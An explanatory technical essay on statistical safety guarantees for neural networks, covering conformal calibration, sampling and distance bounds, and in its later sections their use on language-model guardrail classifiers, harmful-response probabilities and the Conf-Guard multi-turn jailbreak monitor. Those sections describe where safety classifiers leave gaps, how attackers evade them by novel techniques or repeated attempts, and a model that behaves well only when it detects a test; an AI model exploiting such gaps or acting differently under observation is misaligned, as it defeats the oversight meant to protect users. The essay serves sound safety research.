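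A stricter threshold gives a guarantee about the calibration set we have. If we accept only cases whose distance exceeds the second largest of the 99, the rule wrongly accepts at most 5% of non-compliant cases with 96% confidence, but it also rejects more compliant cases. Reducing how much the rate varies between calibration sets takes far more data. Dietrich and colleagues calculate that it takes 72,347 cases to keep the rate within half a percentage point of a 5% target for all but one in a billion calibration sets.

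No choice of threshold gives a guarantee for a particular input. Suppose 5% of a camera system's mistakes happen at night, and the rule accepts all of those and none of the others. The rule meets the 5% target but catches no mistakes at night. We could calibrate separately on night-time mistakes, but we would need at least 19 of them and would have to think of the category in advance. Calibrating separately for every possible input is impossible because most inputs never occur twice.

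### Moving the boundary until the error target is met

We can also move the classifier's boundary instead of adding an acceptance threshold. In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) start with a classifier that labels an input "safe" when some function f(x) is negative. They add an adjustable number ρ, so that the label is "safe" when f(x) + ρ is negative. Raising ρ shrinks the safe region. They call this a scalable classifier, and any two-class classifier can be turned into one this way.

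Each input lies exactly on the boundary at one value of ρ, and that value is its score. For a linear classifier with weights of length 1, the score is the signed distance to the original boundary. For a neural network, it is a score margin. The calibration works as follows:

1. Draw n labelled cases, both safe and unsafe.
2. Compute the scores of the unsafe ones.
3. Set ρ to the r-th largest of those scores, which leaves at most r − 1 unsafe calibration cases in the safe region.

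The theorem lets the user choose an error target ε and a risk δ that the calibration set is misleading. If the calibration set has n cases, where n is at least 7.47 × ln(1/δ)/ε, and r is εn/2, rounded up, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share ε of all cases are both unsafe and inside the region. Carlevaro and colleagues call such a region a probabilistic safety region. For ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, the calibration set needs 10,320 cases and r is 52.

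The guarantee covers the share of *all* cases that are both unsafe and accepted, although the paper at one point describes it as the chance that an accepted case is unsafe. The difference matters when unsafe cases are rare. If fewer than 52 of the 10,320 cases are unsafe, the procedure labels every possible input "safe", because unsafe cases are already rare enough to meet the target. The rule based on 99 non-compliant cases would still reject most of the unsafe cases.

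They tested the method on 20,000 simulated lines of closely spaced vehicles in which the leader brakes suddenly. The measured rates were between 1% and 4% at the 1% target, and reached 16% at the 10% target. With δ at one in a million and thousands of test cases, chance can't explain the larger figures. Either the calibration or test data broke an assumption, or the table reports some other quantity, such as the share of collisions among accepted cases. The region's usefulness also varied a lot with the type of classifier. At the 1% target, it kept about 5,400 safe calibration cases with one type and as few as 825 with another.

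The theory lets us try several classifiers on the same calibration set. If we fix m candidates in advance, the risk δ grows by at most a factor of m, so testing nine raises a risk of one in a million to at most nine in a million. We can then keep whichever region contains the most safe cases.

The follow-up *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same score for conformal prediction. The score for a candidate label measures how far the boundary must move to reach the input. Conformal prediction keeps every label with a low enough score, and the safe region consists of inputs for which "safe" is the only label left.

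They tested this on detecting hidden connections in internet name-lookup (DNS) traffic, using 10,000 examples. The overall error rate stayed below the target for all three classifiers. But errors were more common on normal traffic with one classifier and on hidden connections with another, which is possible because calibrating on both classes together controls only the average error rate across them.

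### Signed distance in the output space

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2024) measures distance between outputs instead of inputs. The signed distance is negative inside the set of outputs that the specification permits, zero on the set's edge and positive outside. For a classifier with one permitted class, the distance from a point inside the set to its edge is the score margin divided by √2, so it does not show how much the input would have to change for the output to leave the set.

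The SAVER software draws random inputs from a chosen noise distribution, runs the network on them and records each output's signed distance to the boundary of the permitted set. If the largest distance is at most zero, every sampled output was permitted. If it is positive, enlarging the permitted set by that amount would make every sampled output acceptable. By the same rank argument as before, a new output is unlikely to have a larger signed distance than the maximum of many earlier ones.

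SAVER's formula requires 12,510 samples to establish a compliance probability of 99.9% with 99.9% confidence. If every run passes, the (1 − q)ⁿ calculation requires only 6,905.

SAVER's second method estimates the whole distribution of signed distances to within a chosen error, then enlarges the set until it contains the required share of samples. The guarantee stated for this method is too strong. If 90% of the samples lie in the enlarged set and the estimate may be off by up to 10 percentage points, we can conclude only that the true probability is at least 80%.

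The same figures appear in an example with a taxiing aircraft. A network estimates the aircraft's position from a noisy camera image, and the aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline. The specification requires the aircraft to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of travel, with probability 90%. The system did not meet this specification. The first method widened the limit to 2.25 metres using 126 samples, and the second widened it to 1.9 metres using 381. Only the 2.25-metre limit has the claimed 90% guarantee.

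Working with outputs gives the answer in useful units. An airport can judge whether 2.25 metres is acceptable much more easily than it can judge a boundary distance of 0.3 in pixel space. However, SAVER's guarantee applies only to the sampled noise distribution, so it depends on a noise model just as the distance bounds do.

### Checking local robustness on a sample

Conformal prediction can use any distance as a score because its guarantee does not depend on the distance being accurate. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, instead use a sample of distances to predict how robust the network will be on new inputs. Their prediction depends on the network's confidence in its answer, which is separate from the statistical confidence in the guarantee.

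For each sampled input, they record that confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different label, as measured by a chosen tool. Suppose no sampled input has confidence of at least κ and a distance below ρ. Their theorem then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

P(distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε/p_min.

Here ε is a small probability that the user chooses, and p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs that reach confidence κ. The result holds simultaneously for every ρ and every κ that meets this limit, so we can choose both after seeing the data.

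The proof treats each input as a point in the plane, with distance and confidence as its coordinates. The inputs that would contradict a claim lie in a quarter-plane with its corner at (ρ, κ). With high probability, a large enough random sample contains a point from every such quarter-plane whose probability is at least ε. A quarter-plane with no sampled points therefore has probability below ε, and dividing by p_min gives a bound among confident inputs only. Because quarter-planes are such simple shapes, the sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or parameters.

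The constants are fairly large. With ε = one in 10,000, p_min = 1% and δ = 1%, the limit on the share is 1% and the sample size is 989,534. If we fixed one pair (ρ, κ) in advance, about 53,000 inputs would be enough to bound the quarter-plane's probability by ε with 99.5% confidence. The additional inputs are needed so that the pair can be chosen later. The paper's other setting has a limit of 5% and uses 31,635 inputs.

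Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the largest with 9.5 million parameters. Results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials, and many of the 19 exceptions came from particular splits of the data. In the worst cases, about 1.7% of confident test images had distances below the predicted minimum, above the 1% limit. This is probably because they could not draw fresh images from the true distribution and instead added Gaussian noise to existing ones.

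They also prove a version for this situation, in which the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ), where Λ is the total variation distance between the sampled and true distributions. In the larger setting, Λ = 0.1% raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.5% raises it above 100%. The theorem therefore guarantees little when the two distributions differ even slightly, although the experimental results were better than that.

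The tool that measures distance is a bigger limitation. Most of the trials used an attack, so the guarantee covers only the distance at which that attack will find an error on new inputs. The other trials used bound propagation, which certifies distances that can be used in a bound on failure probability, such as the isoperimetric bound for Gaussian inputs.

### Conformal and holdout bounds

A simpler way to assess an acceptance rule is to fix it, test it on fresh cases and count the failures. This is called the holdout method. If k of N independent cases fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is the largest rate q at which k or fewer failures would have probability at least β, where 1 − β is the chosen confidence. For k = 0, the bound is the q that solves (1 − q)ᴺ = β.

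Dietrich and colleagues compared the two approaches for reachability, the problem of finding a region that contains the future states of a moving system. They proved that the conformal bound is looser than the holdout bound for the same data and number of failures, where a failure is a state outside the predicted region.

Conformal prediction requires the user to fix the error rate before seeing the calibration cases, but the number of failures k is known only afterwards. Using k therefore requires conformal statements for all N + 1 of its possible values at once, and the permitted risk β must be split among them, leaving β/(N + 1) for each. The holdout method can use the full β because the region does not change.

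The difference was small in their test, which used a simulated oscillator and β = one in a billion:

| Test cases | Holdout bound on the failure rate | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The comparison is a little unfair to conformal prediction, which we mainly use to choose a threshold for an error rate set in advance. If the region is good enough, we can just test it, and if it is too small or too large, we can adjust it with conformal calibration.

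The proof also corrects Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), which assesses neural networks that predict which starting positions are safe for three vehicles that must avoid each other. According to Dietrich and colleagues, Lin and Bansal wrongly set the conformal error rate from the observed number of failures. The objection does not apply to the paper's other theorem, which uses the same binomial calculation as the holdout method.

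That theorem allows some failures in the sample, so it can certify a larger region. An earlier method accepted only regions with no observed failures and certified 99.999% safety for a region with a volume of 0.56. Lin and Bansal accepted a few failures and certified 99.974% safety for a volume of 0.81. The permitted failure rate is 26 times as high, so whether the larger region is preferable depends on the application.

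### Restoring coverage under a bounded attack

An attacker breaks exchangeability by changing the new case after we have calibrated on ordinary ones. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) restores the guarantee for attacks that move the input by no more than a known distance. It uses prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels that should include the true one at least 90% of the time. A label's score is one minus the probability the network gives it, and the list includes every label whose score is at or below the calibrated threshold.

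One version of their method runs a verifier on each new input. For every label, the verifier computes a lower bound on the score across all inputs within the attack radius of the new one, and the method uses that bound in place of the ordinary score. If an attacker has altered the input, the original lies within that radius, so the bound for the true label is no higher than that label's score on the original. The list therefore includes the true label whenever the ordinary list for the original input would.

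The other version uses the verifier during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on the score an attack could produce, which raises the threshold. New inputs then need no verification, but changing the attack radius requires recalibrating.

On CIFAR-10, with attacks of ℓ2 length up to 0.03, the results were:

| Method | Lists that included the true label | Average number of labels, out of 10 |
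|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8% | 1.7 |
| Verifier on new inputs | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| Verifier during calibration | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Earlier method based on randomized smoothing | 100% | 10 |

The earlier method listed every label, which is always valid but not useful. The verified lists were much shorter but still conservative, with nearly 99% coverage for a 90% target. The attack was mild, lowering ordinary coverage by only about two percentage points. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers would fail on large networks or produce bounds too loose to help.

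When the score is an exact boundary distance, a simpler repair works without a verifier, both during calibration and afterwards. If an attacker can move an input by at most *a* without changing its true class, we raise the acceptance threshold by *a*.

1. If the network was already wrong on the original input, the attack can increase its distance by at most a. The rule accepts it only if the original distance exceeded the old threshold, which happens at most 5% of the time.
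2. If the network was right and the attack made it wrong, the input crossed the boundary on the way. It is now at most a from the boundary, so the rule rejects it.

The same argument works with certified distances from a network built with a known Lipschitz constant, because they too change by at most a. It does not work with distances estimated by attacks, which can change by more than a when the input changes slightly. So the quality of the distance matters again when somebody can choose the input.

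### Exchangeability or a noise model

The conformal rule and the half-space bound can use the same measured distance, but they need different things to be true:

| | Half-space bound | Conformal acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | The noise added to one input | The calibration cases and the new case |
| Main assumptions | Gaussian noise, and a flat boundary or a convex E | Exchangeable cases |
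| Distance | A certified lower bound | Any score, computed in the same way for every case |
| Labelled failures needed | None | At least 19 for a 5% limit |
| Smallest possible limit | None | 1/(K + 1) |
| Covers inputs that the network already mislabels | No | Yes |

An error in σ can make the half-space bound far too low. The conformal rule doesn't need σ, because the calibration cases already contain the sensor's noise. But if the sensor deteriorates after calibration, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the rule can fail too.

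Such changes matter less for the conformal rule because its target is modest. If new non-compliant cases come from a distribution within a total variation distance of 1% of the old one, the rule accepts at most 6% of them instead of 5%. Adding 1% to a half-space bound of 3 in 10 million would raise it to about 1%, more than 30,000 times the original bound. Neither method protects against a change of unknown size.

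### The cost of very small failure rates

With a sampling method, raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than lowering the failure rate to be ruled out. If no failures occur, the number of runs needed for confidence 1 − β is about ln(1/β) divided by that rate. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, which takes only eight times as many runs as 99% confidence. Lowering the rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. At 99% confidence, a single failure in the sample raises the number of runs needed for the same rate by 44%.

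The conformal rule is even more demanding because it must be calibrated on non-compliant cases. To accept at most one in 100,000 non-compliant cases, it needs at least 99,999 of them for calibration. If 1% of all cases are non-compliant, we would have to label about ten million cases to find that many.

Slow simulations can make these numbers impractical. Simulating the taxiing aircraft 381 times took two hours, or about 19 seconds per run. At that speed, it would take nearly three years to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

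*Adaptive multilevel splitting* avoids most of this computation by breaking a rare event into a series of common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks, using the function that defines E in their work as the violation score. For a classifier, this is the highest score among the other classes minus the permitted class's score, so it rises to zero at a failure.

1. Draw a set of random inputs from the noise distribution and compute their violation scores.
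2. Set a level that a fixed share of them reach, such as the top 10%.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the survivors until the set is back to its original size.
4. Move each copy at random many times, rejecting any move that takes it below the level. The moves are designed so that the copies spread out over the part of the noise distribution above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares together.

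If 10% of the inputs survive each level, nine levels correspond to a probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With 1,000 inputs and 100 moves per copy, this takes about 800,000 runs. If the moves made the copies fully independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need around 12 billion runs for the same precision.

When failure is impossible, the basic algorithm never stops, because the level keeps rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum, and report that probability as zero.

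That zero is an estimate and doesn't prove that there are no failures. The algorithm follows rising violation scores, so it can miss a small region of failures surrounded by inputs with low scores. It can also settle in one failure region and miss another, as subset simulation, a closely related method, did in Breitung's example. Each failure it does find is a real input that anyone can check, but the estimated probability has no confidence level comparable to the one from counting independent runs.

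## Distance bounds for language model safety classifiers

Conformal and sampling methods carry over to text fairly easily because they need only a score for each case. Distance bounds are harder to apply because they need a space in which a small change is meaningful, and text has no such space. Words are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of distance, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while changing every word.

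Language models can also respond very differently to two versions of the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated how often each version would get a harmful response. For one question put to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewrite.

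Language model safety is also harder to specify. The aircraft networks had numerical limits on positions, speeds and advice, but "harmful" has no formula, so in practice people define it by collecting examples or by training another model to judge.

### Distance inside the model

A guardrail classifier screens text for a chatbot. It gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold τ. Many of these classifiers consist of a large language model followed by a simple classification head. The language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, h, called its representation. The head computes w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fixed, and the sigmoid function converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.

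The sigmoid always increases, so the score is above τ exactly when w·h + b is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The boundary in the space of representations is therefore flat, and the signed distance from h to it is

r = (w·h + b − ln(τ/(1 − τ)))/‖w‖.

Computing r takes one dot product and one division, without an attack or a Lipschitz constant. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is the same line as in the earlier two-class example, and the point (1, 3) is again 2 away from it. Raising τ to 0.8 moves the line and reduces the distance to 1.72.

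This r is exact, but it measures changes to the representation h. Nobody adds Gaussian noise to h, and we don't know how far a change of wording can move it. A Lipschitz constant for the language model would require a distance between texts, and standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. A probability bound therefore needs another source of randomness, and the obvious candidate is the random draw of the next harmful prompt.

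### Boxes around harmful prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, took this route. They trained three guardrail classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and used 10,000 toxic exchanges from a public dataset to define a harmful region for each:

1. Run the classifier on every exchange and record the representations.
2. Rotate the axes to line up with the directions in which the representations vary most.
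3. Take the smallest and largest value along each axis. These limits form a box that contains all the representations.
4. Rotate the head's weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged.
5. Find the lowest score anywhere in the box.

The last step needs no search because each coordinate adds its own term wᵢhᵢ to the score. The term is smallest at the lower end of the coordinate's range if the weight is positive, and at the upper end if it is negative. Choosing these ends for all coordinates gives the corner of the box with the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, so is every other score in the box.

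The proof is correct, but the corner can be far from any real prompt. Suppose three harmful prompts have the representations (0, 4), (2, 1) and (1, 3). With the head above, all three score above 0.99. The box around them runs from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 4, and its worst corner, (0, 1), scores 0.27. The box therefore fails at a threshold of 0.5, even though the classifier classifies all three prompts correctly by a wide margin.

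This gets much worse in high dimensions. Suppose 768 uncorrelated coordinates, a typical number for BERT, contribute equally to the variation in w·h + b. A box around 10,000 Gaussian points would extend nearly four standard deviations each way along every axis. At the corner where w·h + b is lowest, its value would be more than 100 standard deviations below average.

Kezins and colleagues tested three classifiers at two thresholds, and every box failed, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts. They argue that the failures reflect real gaps in the classifiers, because some of the 10,000 known toxic exchanges had scores as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. Those scores are good evidence of gaps, but they come from running the classifiers on the exchanges, and the boxes add little. A single box around all 10,000 representations fails if the classifier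 misses even one exchange.

Passing the test might not have been desirable either, because a classifier that passed would have to block the harmless exchanges inside the boxes too. The researchers built the boxes from 9,900 toxic exchanges and checked which of 100 new toxic and 100 harmless ones fell inside. The single GPT-2 box contained 83 of the toxic exchanges, but its precision was only 56%, so it also contained about 65 of the harmless ones.

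### A Gaussian mixture gives a weighted sum of half-space terms

Their other construction replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution that is a weighted combination of several bell-shaped clouds. They fitted it to the representations of the toxic exchanges. Cloud c has weight π_c, and the weights sum to 1. The signed distance from its centre to the boundary is r_c, and its standard deviation in the direction of w is σ_c.

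A vector drawn from cloud c falls on the wrong side of the boundary with probability Φ(−r_c/σ_c), so for the whole mixture

P(missed) = π₁Φ(−r₁/σ₁) + π₂Φ(−r₂/σ₂) + …

Each term is the half-space bound from earlier, which is exact here because the boundary is flat. The paper's formula uses means and covariance matrices, but dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by ‖w‖ puts it in terms of distances. For example, suppose 90% of the weight is in a cloud three standard deviations inside the boundary and 10% is in a cloud one standard deviation inside. The classifier misses 1.7% of draws, nearly all of them from the 10% cloud.

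The table compares the results with plain counts on 200 test exchanges, derived from the paper's accuracy figures. For BERT and GPT-2, the lower threshold is the lowest score of any toxic test exchange, so it catches all 100 toxic exchanges. For Llama, the lowest toxic score is also the threshold that best separates the toxic exchanges from the rest.

| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic exchanges caught, out of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked, out of 100 | Share caught according to the mixture |
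|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

The BERT mixture has a single cloud, so 55% means that its centre is only about 0.13 standard deviations inside the boundary. Lowering the threshold raises the figure to 100%, but it also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless exchanges.

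The mixture is also inconsistent with the counts. The Llama threshold equals the lowest of 100 toxic scores, so by the rank argument behind conformal prediction, it should miss a new toxic exchange from the same source only about 1% of the time. The mixture puts that rate at 20%. Either the 100 test exchanges were unusually easy or the mixture fits the representations poorly. I think a poor fit is more likely, because the Llama mixture leaves out correlations between coordinates within each cloud. Fitting all the correlations would take far more examples than there are coordinates.

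None of this proves that a new harmful prompt will fall inside the region. The single Llama box contained only 23% of the new toxic exchanges, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%, so even a perfect proof about the single box would leave out most of them. The high-density region of the mixture with uncorrelated coordinates contained up to 97% of new toxic exchanges, but those exchanges came from the same dataset. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that kinds of harm missing from the examples get no certificate. Attackers also have a strong incentive to look for prompts outside the region, which is another form of the problem of wrong boundaries.

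### Harmful responses to one prompt

Another approach bounds the probability of a harmful response without using the classifier's decision boundary. A chatbot usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution that the model computes, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful response the next.

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses from each of five models to each of 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token. When sampled 10,000 times per question, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Testing one response per question therefore gives very little information about rare failures.

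Sampling 10,000 responses per question takes a lot of compute, but *importance sampling* reduces the number needed. It samples from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful text more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a response. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

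The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far too low in a typical run. If the original model fails in a way that the altered copy rarely reproduces, most sets of samples will miss it. Plain sampling with 10,000 responses can't check a probability like 1 in 8 million, so the figure for the original wording of the question about Llama above has only the method to support it. The 28% for the rewritten question is easy to check this way.

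They also use the estimates to predict the worst question in a larger set. If a share F of questions have a harm probability below some level, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Predictions based on 30% of the rewrites were accurate for the other 70%. But a random split puts rewrites of nearly every original question in both groups, so the test doesn't show how well the method would predict risk on new topics.

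In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) seek guarantees instead of estimates. They start with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which turns a count of harmful responses into lower and upper limits on their probability at a chosen confidence level. When no harmful responses occur, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit comes from (1 − q)ⁿ, the probability that n responses are all harmless if each is harmful with probability q. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the upper limit for the model Phi-4 on one question was about 26%, the value that a dozen harmless responses would give.

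Their main contribution is a lower bound that needs no confidence level. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. If an opening passage is already harmful, the whole branch that follows it counts as harmful. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far can therefore never exceed the true probability of a harmful response.

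The tree is far too large to explore in full, so the search needs guidance:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, and average the model's internal representations for each group.
2. Take the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.
3. Expand the branch that combines a high probability with a representation pointing in that direction.
4. Whenever a branch becomes harmful, add its probability to the bound and stop expanding it.

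A bad direction wastes time but can't make the bound false.

On a question about dangerous materials, the lower bound for Llama-3.2-3B reached 6 in 10 million, while the upper limit from sampling was 4.9%, about 80,000 times higher. The lower bound for Phi-4 on a similar question was at most 3 in 100 trillion. These results prove that the models can produce text that counts as harmful, but a lower bound can't show that a model is safe. In three of the experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, a precise but crude specification.

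The tree could also give a proved upper bound, similar to how branch-and-bound verifiers handle undecided boxes. The probability of a harmful response is at most 1 minus the total probability of the finished harmless responses. For long responses, this bound would be close to 1 and therefore useless. But Llama-3.2-3B's responses to that question averaged only about ten tokens, with about 95 responses from 1,000 tokens. If a few short refusals account for most of the probability, the bound could be quite tight.

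### Rare outputs over many prompts

A bound for one prompt doesn't account for variation across prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew prompts at random and had the model always choose the most likely next token, so that only the prompt was random. They then estimated how often the model would choose one particular token.

The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured using about 4.3 billion prompts. Each method then estimated those probabilities using about 65,000 prompts.

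Their *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* is close to the first-order reliability method. The model computes its final scores from a representation by linear operations, so the representations that produce the target token form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. The method works as follows:

1. Collect representations from n random prompts, then shift and rescale them so that they have mean zero, no correlations and the same variance in every direction.
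2. Find the shortest vector from the origin to the region that produces the target token. An engineer would call its endpoint the design point.
3. Split each representation into its component along that direction and the remainder.
4. Combine every component with every remainder, which gives n² artificial representations from n real ones.
5. Report the share of these that fall in the region.

The representations aren't Gaussian. If they were, Φ(−distance) would be an upper bound, because the region is convex. The method instead uses the measured components and remainders in place of a normal curve. Pairing each component with each remainder across 65,000 prompts gives over four billion combinations, enough in principle to see events with a probability of one in a billion.

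The recombination is valid only if the component and the remainder are independent, and removing correlations doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose the component along the chosen direction is large only when the remainder points away from the region. The method would then combine those large components with remainders from other prompts and count failures that no real prompt causes.

Wu and Hilton scored each method with a loss that depends on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The average losses were:

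| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the score margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen jointly | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The normal curve performs barely better than giving every token the same estimate, which is a bad sign for any method that extrapolates a bell curve into the far tail. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is clearly better but still less accurate than importance sampling, and giving it more prompts didn't close the gap. All the scores overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in real use.

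Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the independence assumption mostly makes Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimate the probability of rare events. They replaced the recombination with adaptive multilevel splitting in the space of representations. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with the older method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method relies on a distribution fitted to the representations, so the quality of that fit limits its accuracy.

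Importance sampling requires finding prompts that cause the failure, which is sometimes impossible in practice. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability of that output. The center is more concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes approximating the distribution of values at each layer, for example by a Gaussian, and carrying the approximation through to the output. At the time, these methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments.

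The experimental conditions also differ greatly from those of a deployed chatbot. Every token in a prompt was independent of the others, and the failure was a single token, which a filter could easily block. None of the methods gives a guaranteed upper bound.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) give prompts a precise distribution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They draw a short Gaussian vector, map it to one point in another model's token space for each position in the prompt, and pick the token nearest each point. Each sequence of tokens then corresponds to a convex region of Gaussian space. In principle, the isoperimetric bound would apply to the set of failing vectors, whatever its shape, but it would need certified distances in that space, and a model that we can observe only through its responses doesn't provide them.

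Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation, with as few as 200 responses, to estimate how often a model writes at excessive length or repeats itself. The estimates varied a lot with the model used to build the prompts, so the researchers treat them as a standard for comparing models, not as failure rates in ordinary use.

### Conf-Guard: calibrating on attacks

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal prediction to conversations in which a user tries to obtain harmful output over several turns. The system computes a safety score after each turn and ends the conversation if the score is at or below a threshold. It can check the score before the user sees the latest response.

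The calibration set consists of malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the first unsafe response appears. As in split conformal prediction, the threshold is set by counting how many calibration conversations the system stops before the first unsafe response. The main experiments use 416 calibration conversations, and a 95% target requires stopping at least 397 of them in time. If a new malicious conversation is exchangeable with those, there is at least a 95% probability that the system stops it before showing an unsafe response.

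One score comes from an existing guardrail classifier. Another is the distance between the latest turn and its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless turns, measured after a model converts the text into vectors. A large distance suggests that something unusual is happening. No theorem connects this distance to harm, but the guarantee doesn't depend on such a theorem. Adding the distance generally reduced the number of harmless conversations that the system stopped for the same target.

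Zhang and colleagues found no statistically meaningful violation of the guarantee in 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting. The guarantee also held with only 15 to 60 calibration conversations. With 15 calibration conversations, however, any target above 15/16, or 93.75%, forces the system to stop every conversation immediately.

To see how useful the scores are, they also set the thresholds to stop 5% of harmless conversations and measured how many attacks succeeded. The guarantee on attacks doesn't apply to thresholds chosen this way. "Compliant" means that they had instructed the chatbot to put helpfulness ahead of safety:

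| Source of the attacks | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| People, compliant chatbot | 56.2% | 47.2% |
| Gemini | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini, compliant chatbot | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT, compliant chatbot | 3.8% | 3.4% |

Conf-Guard was better in five of the six cases, but attacks written by people were much harder to stop than those written by language models. Limiting human attacks to a 5% success rate would mean stopping well over 5% of harmless conversations.

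Exchangeability allows attackers to adapt from turn to turn, as long as each new conversation comes from the same mix of attackers as the calibration set. The assumption fails when somebody invents a new technique. When calibration used some attack strategies and testing used others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

Repeated attempts are another problem, because the 95% applies to one conversation. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each stopped conversation could succeed sooner.
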